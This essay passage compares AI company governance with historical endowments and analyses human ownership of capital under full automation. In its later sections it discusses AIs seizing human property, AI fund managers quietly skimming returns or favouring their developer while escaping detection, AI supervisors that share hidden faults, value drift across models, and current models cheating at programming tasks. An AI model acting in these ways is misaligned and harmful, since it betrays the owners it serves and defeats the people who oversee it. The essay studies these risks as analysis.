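The OpenAI Foundation gave up most of what it would have gained if the company were extraordinarily successful, in return for a larger gain from ordinary success. This may have been a fair exchange, because its old claim on profits above the investors' caps was less secure than it looks. The cap on Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 was $60 billion, but it was to rise by 20% a year from 2025 and would have passed $370 billion after ten years, so the Foundation might never have been paid. OpenAI also promised the Foundation extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which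 restores part of the gain it gave up.

Anthropic's stockholders are entitled to everything left after the company meets its other obligations. The trust has votes but no share of the profits, so even if the trustees do their job perfectly, it provides no income to anyone outside the company. Humanity can benefit only through what the company makes and how carefully it behaves.

Almost nobody has both the right and a reason to sue OpenAI's charity. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives the company's value as $852 billion. The charity's stake of about a quarter is worth about $26 for each person alive, or roughly a dollar a year at a 4% payout, which gives any one person little reason to sue. Besides the attorneys general, the person who came forward was Musk, a donor with a rival company. He asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charity, but he also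 stood to gain if his competitor lost its leaders. Christ's Hospital similarly watched over Reading's charity in the hope of getting its money.

Anthropic says that the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can enforce its trust. Both can watch the trustees, but stockholders are likely to sue if the trustees' caution costs them money, and much less likely to sue if the trustees neglect safety and the share price rises. Attorneys general supervise charities, but Anthropic did not describe its trust as one.

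The purposes are hard to change openly, but the safeguards around them are less secure. OpenAI's company cannot change its mission without the Foundation's written consent, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, took more than a year to review the last restructuring. The memorandum does not give California's attorney general a veto, although he can still go to court. It also leaves the Foundation's board free to give up the special shares that give the Foundation control, so a later board could end that control without changing the mission.

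Anthropic's trustees can make most amendments to the trust by agreement with the company's board or its stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic defended this as a precaution in an experiment, and a trust that nobody could correct would risk becoming as rigid as the old waqfs. But the 2023 description did not include the size of the majority. With a 60% threshold, the trustees would keep their power only as long as investors allowed it, whereas with a 95% threshold a few loyal stockholders could protect them.

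The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and neither attorney general obtained a vote in that choice for anyone outside. By October 2026, at least two directors, including Kolter, had to have no seat on the company's board. The others may serve on both boards, as Altman does, so he helps supervise his own work as the company's chief executive. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their duty to the mission, and the company's compliance officer helps provide it.

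Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so they can decline to re-elect a colleague they disagree with. The first trustees came from organisations such as the RAND Corporation and a global health charity, and had no obvious reason to favour investors. But two had left by April 2024, and the trust had only three members for more than a year. Under the rules Anthropic described, only the remaining trustees could fill the empty seats.

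## Whether human claims on AI-run capital would fare as endowments have

OpenAI's charity and Anthropic's trust each have a say in one company. A much larger idea is that everyone could one day live on income from companies like these. If AI systems and robots did almost every job better and more cheaply than people, few people could earn a living from wages. But people could still own land, machines and shares, and live on the income from this capital while AI systems managed it.

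### An economy that no longer needs workers

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) work out who would own what in such an economy. Trammell is the economist who argued with Gwern about the survival of waqfs. They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth becomes concentrated among fewer and fewer people until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks up the fortunes. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Owners of capital have therefore received only about 20% to 40% of income in developed countries.

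If robots can use tools in place of workers, extra capital stays useful however much of it there is, and capital owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Trammell and Patel call this full automation. People might still work, and might even earn a lot, but production would not depend on them.

Income would then follow ownership, which is very unequal. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. The richest 1% hold 54% of the public company shares that American households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Much of what poorer families do own is cheap housing, which does not help make robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The coefficient is 0 if everyone receives the same income and 1 if one person receives all of it. The highest recorded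 for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Many people would therefore have no capital to live from. They would depend on government payments or charity, much like the people who ate at Hurrem Sultan's kitchen.

Trammell and Patel note that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. They expect rich investors to keep a similar advantage, partly because fast-growing companies now stay private for longer. They also expect a growing share of income to go to family trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and to charitable trusts that spend slowly. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back by working, so parents would have a strong reason to limit what their children can spend. The rule that American foundations must spend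 5% a year would hardly slow their growth if capital earned many times that.

The world they describe would contain far more perpetual funds than today's. They ask what would happen if property rights lasted, but say less about why those rights would last.

### Would AI systems leave human property alone?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel assume humans survive and remain the main owners of capital, can still make sensible investment decisions when machines outthink them, and live under laws that protect private property on any scale. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from these assumptions, but finds them so unlikely that he thinks inequality among humans is the wrong thing to worry about. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, who says that one might as well write "I OWN YOU" on an index card and wave it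 at the sea.

Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, tries to explain in *The case for AI property rights* why powerful AIs might respect human claims on capital. He starts with Alaska, where the non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and could win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next and stop investing. In his view, property rights depend more on this mutual fear than on affection or a balance of force.

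He would therefore let AIs earn wages, make contracts and own property, so that they too would have something to lose. He has in mind future AIs with fairly consistent goals, not today's models. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, makes a related proposal, arguing that present law gives humans and AIs each a reason to disable the other first, and that contracts and property would let them make small, repeated trades instead. Salib and Goldstein's argument assumes that AIs would still want to buy human labour, while Assadi's would hold even if humans did nothing except collect their income.

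Assadi's main example of what happens without property rights is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also in a civil war, so confiscation can't account for the whole decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who did the country's work, while nobody would need the work of the humans in Assadi's scenario.

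In the interview, Filan raised the possibility that AIs could decide to protect everyone who produces something and take the property of everyone who does not. A productive AI would have no reason to fear that rule. Assadi answered that each generation of AIs will become obsolete in turn, so a capable AI that helped to rob unproductive humans would set a precedent for being robbed itself once it was obsolete. Even an AI that could never become obsolete might need weaker AIs to work for it, and they might refuse if they expected to be robbed next.

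Filan also worried about a chain reaction, since one seizure would make others less shocking. He imagined that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting one. With a hundred such AIs acting independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought the other AIs might stop the culprit to protect the system.

His argument also depends on many AIs of different abilities joining the economy gradually. A single system that became far more capable than everybody else within days would have nobody to fear. He puts the chance of such a software explosion at 5% to 10%. He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% if AIs have property rights, and thinks it might be twice as high if they don't.

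Assadi mostly uses conquests to show that total expropriation is rare. For example, the British left some Indian royal houses their land, and the houses kept it until 1948. The Tasmanians lost everything to British settlers, but he points out that the two groups had never shared a property system. Endowments are a harder test for his theory, because the rulers who seized them shared their legal system. When Henry VIII took the monasteries, ordinary landowners kept their own estates, and many bought monastic land and defended the seizure. Everyone could tell church land from lay land, and it might be just as easy to tell humans from AIs. Mowshowitz expects AIs to take human property eventually while respecting each other's.

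The waqfs give Assadi some support, however. The judges who resisted seizures in Mamluk Egypt lived on waqf income, so they were defending their own livelihoods. An AI with its own savings might not care much about a human pension fund, but one that held shares in the same companies as the fund would lose money if somebody seized those companies.

AIs might also respect property simply because their makers trained them to. The LessWrong post *on owning galaxies* mocks the belief that shares in OpenAI will one day buy galaxies. A commenter, apparently the blogger Scott Alexander, defended a modest version of the belief. AI companies already train their models to follow a written specification, which includes serving users well and obeying the law. If this training kept working as the models grew more powerful, he argued, money and property could survive because nobody would have had time to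 replace them.

Other readers replied that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they have not fully absorbed the specification. They also pointed out that somebody can rewrite it. Alexander answered that a chief executive would need his staff's cooperation, and that earlier safety teams at OpenAI had quit and founded competitors. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of one person acting alone, but it is less reassuring about a company whose staff and shareholders would all gain from rewriting the specification.

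### Losing ground without any theft

Some people expect the human share of the economy to dwindle even if everyone obeys the law. They compare human owners to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and factories and railways needed capital. Yet within two centuries most of them had become minor figures, because the new wealth took forms they did not understand or could not easily buy. Investors today have the same difficulty, since index funds hold established companies and most new companies never sell shares to the public.

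Lenders and landlords also can't know exactly what each borrower or tenant would be willing to pay, so part of the gain stays with whoever uses the capital. If AIs could keep their gains, they would soon have capital of their own, which would grow too. If 1% of the value of human-owned capital passed to AIs in this way every year, then after a century humans would hold about 37% (0.99^100) of what they would otherwise have had. At 0.1% a year they would keep about 90%, and at 5% a year they would keep less than 1%.

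The better reply is that owners lose wealth to agents who work for themselves. If developers solved alignment, so that AIs reliably pursued their owners' interests, and such AIs performed as well as any others, humans would have no agency problem. It would be as if industrialists and workers in 1800 had devoted themselves to enriching the aristocrats, in proportion to the capital the aristocrats held. A weaker reply is that aristocratic families are still rich on average. The families people have heard of are the ones that kept their money, so this is like judging endowments by the colleges that survived.

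Solving alignment would not stop another loss, because human owners have to live on their capital. An AI or a trust that spends nothing can reinvest all its income. Suppose that all capital earns 20% a year after inflation and costs, and that the other owners reinvest almost everything, so that the economy grows by 20% too. By the payout equation, human funds that pay out 2% grow by only 18%:

| Yearly payout from human funds | What the funds can buy after 50 years, compared with the start | Their share of the economy, compared with the start |
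|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7,400 times as much | 81% |
| 1% | 6,000 times as much | 66% |
| 2% | 3,900 times as much | 43% |
| 5% | 1,100 times as much | 12% |

These growth rates are invented, and far higher than any a large economy has sustained. They show that human owners could become very rich and still lose most of their share of the economy, even if their managers stole nothing. Owners that rich could easily spend a smaller part of their capital, which would slow the loss. Trammell and Patel likewise expect almost everything to end up with whoever starts out rich, saves the most and takes the right amount of risk.

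Whether the loss matters depends on what people want to buy. Mowshowitz would be happy with a thousand times his current wealth even if somebody else owned a galaxy. A small levy could also support people without capital. An economy that grew by 20% a year would be 95 times as large after 25 years, so 1% of its output would be worth nearly all of today's. But land and energy would stay limited, and how much of them an owner could buy would depend on his share of the economy. That share may also determine his political power, which Mowshowitz considers the better reason to worry about inequality.

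### Fixed payments and the residual

Of these writers, only Trammell and Patel use endowments as evidence, mainly to show how funds grow. Assadi draws on conquests and revolutions, and others draw on the aristocracy. None compares AI-run capital with almshouses or waqfs, so any lesson from those institutions is an inference these writers have not endorsed.

The almsmen of St Cross suffered because they had a fixed claim and the master took what was left. Shareholders are in a better position, since what is left legally belongs to them. A person who lived on a government payment or a pension would be in the almsmen's position, and fast growth would make it worse. A pension that only keeps up with prices falls to 14% of its original size relative to the economy in a century at 2% growth, and in eleven years at 20%.

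Savings accounts would have the same weakness as the cash waqfs of Bursa, whose fixed lending rates could leave much of the profit to the borrower. Trammell and Patel note that private companies can already borrow the money that millions of people keep in safe, low-interest accounts. If a bank kept its promise to pay savers 5% a year while the companies earned 30%, $100 in savings would grow to $265 in twenty years, and $100 invested in the companies would grow to about $19,000.

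Even a shareholder may not receive his share of a company's profit when he needs it, because managers decide how much to pay out. American nonprofits with excess endowments kept them for years. A person with no wages can't wait as long for a dividend as someone with a job.

### What an AI manager could gain

An AI manager would need no house, family income or retirement. It would have no relatives to appoint to posts, and because it has no use for leisure, it would not neglect its work as Adam Smith's professors did. This removes many of the usual reasons managers capture endowments.

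An AI manager with no wish to enrich itself might still have goals that differ from the owners'. If developers trained it by rewarding the fund's growth, it could acquire the same bias as an investment officer whose pay rises with the size of the fund, and it might hold back payouts to keep the fund larger.

A second danger is that the manager might serve its developer's interests. Assadi thinks it would be easy today to train Anthropic's model Claude to hand most of its wages to Anthropic, if the law allowed it to earn any. He gives this as a reason companies would keep building AIs that had legal rights. But a developer that can do this can also train a manager to buy the developer's services or favour its partners. The owners might never notice, because the developer would know much more about the manager than they did. The boards that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic would then have a role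 in protecting the savings of people who had never dealt with either company.

By an old test, theft is profitable when *d* > *pL*, where *d* is the sum taken, *p* the chance of discovery and *L* the penalty. The same test can be used to judge Assadi's proposal to let AIs save money. A court cannot take property from an AI that owns nothing, although its developer could shut it down or retrain it. Letting the AI save money raises *L*, as Assadi intends, but may also raise *d* by giving it somewhere to keep what it takes. The trustees and masters who misused endowments had property of their own and a great deal to lose, and this did not stop them when nobody was watching. Property rights for AIs are therefore likely to help most where *p* is already high.

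Owners would find it nearly impossible to detect a small, steady loss caused by the manager from returns alone. Suppose a fund's yearly return typically varies by 15 percentage points, and the manager costs the owners one point a year. Chance variation in the average return shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so it would take about 900 years for the shortfall to be twice the usual effect of luck. Comparing the fund with similar ones would reduce this to 36 years if the gap between them typically varied by only three points. Wellington Burt's heirs had the same difficulty with a human manager. But if one AI model ran all the similar funds and took one point from each, the comparison would not show the loss.

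### Supervision by other AI systems

Most owners couldn't follow an AI manager's reasoning, so other AI systems would have to check it. This could work much better than past oversight. An AI supervisor could read every charity's accounts every year, which American state officials are too few to do, and it wouldn't have to wait for newspapers to report scandals. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could similarly catch countries that cheat on a tax treaty.

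The advantage depends on the supervisor failing in different ways from the manager. If one AI in ten had a hidden fault that made it betray its owners, a manager and supervisor from unrelated developers would both have such a fault in only 1% of cases. Two copies of the same model would both have it in 10% of cases, so the supervisor would add no protection against that fault. Human boards that choose their own members have a milder form of this problem. Owners would want supervisors from a rival company, as John Kendrick wanted Christ's Hospital to watch over Reading, but they would need enough rivals to choose from.

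Assadi doubts that separate AIs would always act together against humans. He argues that they would still have private information and trouble trusting one another's promises, and that even bots they built jointly to enforce a treaty might contain hidden flaws. If he is right, this protects human property and makes supervision by rival AIs more credible.

### New models in place of new trustees

An AI manager would not die, but its owners or developer would replace it with a newer model, perhaps often. Assadi expects AIs' values to drift as people copy and modify the systems. He wants property rights in place partly because alignment that works for the first systems may fail for later ones.

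In the model of trustees who each serve ten years and pass on 95% of the purpose they inherited, about 60% remains after a century. If a new AI model took over every six months and preserved 95% each time, 36% would remain after ten years. To match the human trustees over a century, each new AI model would have to preserve about 99.7%.

It may be possible to limit drift from one AI manager to the next, because software allows checks that nobody could make on a trustee. Engineers could ask the original model to judge its successor's decisions, or give both models the same thousand cases and compare the answers, and regularly correct the successor. But the developer would usually run the tests and decide when to retire the old model, so it could replace the manager a founder chose with one she would not have chosen.

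### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

States often had reasons to leave endowments alone. Rulers needed taxes and loans from the people who founded endowments, and angry subjects could get a seizure reversed, as they did after Mehmed II died.

AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Governments and companies have looked after people partly because they needed them as workers, soldiers, customers and taxpayers. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies and kept order with robots would need much less from its citizens. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whose objection Mowshowitz shares, expects humans to lose their capital and their ability to use force, and then their control of the state.

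Trammell and Patel accept the danger but think democracy could survive it. People can have power because production needs them or because they could do serious damage, and technology may spread the power to do damage widely. They say citizens would have to build institutions that kept power widely shared, just as people had to go to the gym once work stopped keeping them fit. Mowshowitz doubts that threats would work against far more capable systems. A threat of damage is also a poor way to protect a pension, since carrying it out would destroy part of the capital pensioners live on.

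While democracy lasted, though, governments could tax capital more easily than now in some respects. They would not have to leave people much of their income to make them work, and voters tend to dislike inherited fortunes more than earned ones. Taxing capital in only one country would be harder. Suppose an investor holds equal capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and he puts all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that he would have twice as much in the low-tax country after about a decade at a 5% return, and in less than a year at 100%. They conclude that governments would need a global tax, but admit that agreeing on one would be difficult.

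### What living owners can do

Almsmen could not dismiss the master of their hospital, Burt's heirs could not break his trust, and the unborn beneficiaries of a waqf could not act at all. By contrast, people who directly owned shares in AI-run companies could vote against directors, sue them or sell. They could also lobby for better laws before full automation, while governments still needed their work.

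Selling protects an owner only if another manager is better. If a few models ran most of the economy, he would be choosing between copies of the same ones. But he could hire his own AI adviser. Trammell and Patel expect AI to make investment advice equally good for everyone with the same budget, although richer investors could afford more of it. Even a modest saver might then have better help than any almsman had against the master's lawyers. So even if the knowledge gap between people and machines widened, the gap between people could narrow.

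An AI might also follow a deed more faithfully than successive human trustees would. It could keep the founder's exact words and her explanations, and apply them consistently long after everyone who knew her had died. Trammell and Patel suggest that it may be easier to commit AIs than humans to a fixed policy. They expect people to use this to restrain their heirs, as landowners once did with fee tails.

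Perfect obedience by AI managers would worsen the trade-off between rigidity and capture in a fast-changing economy. If a founder's instructions lost 20% of their usefulness each year, they would fall below 70% of their original usefulness in less than two years. Managers who strictly followed them could do more harm than greedy ones, and a court that revised deeds every 25 years would act far too late. Founders would have to state broad aims instead, which would give the AI manager back much of the discretion that exact obedience was supposed to remove.

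Restraining heirs would also take away their best protection against a bad manager, which is the ability to withdraw their money. Trammell and Patel mention that a government might have to cap how fast poorer people could spend their capital, because anyone who used it up would have nothing left to live on. Such a cap would prevent that, but it would also keep people from taking their money away from a bad manager.
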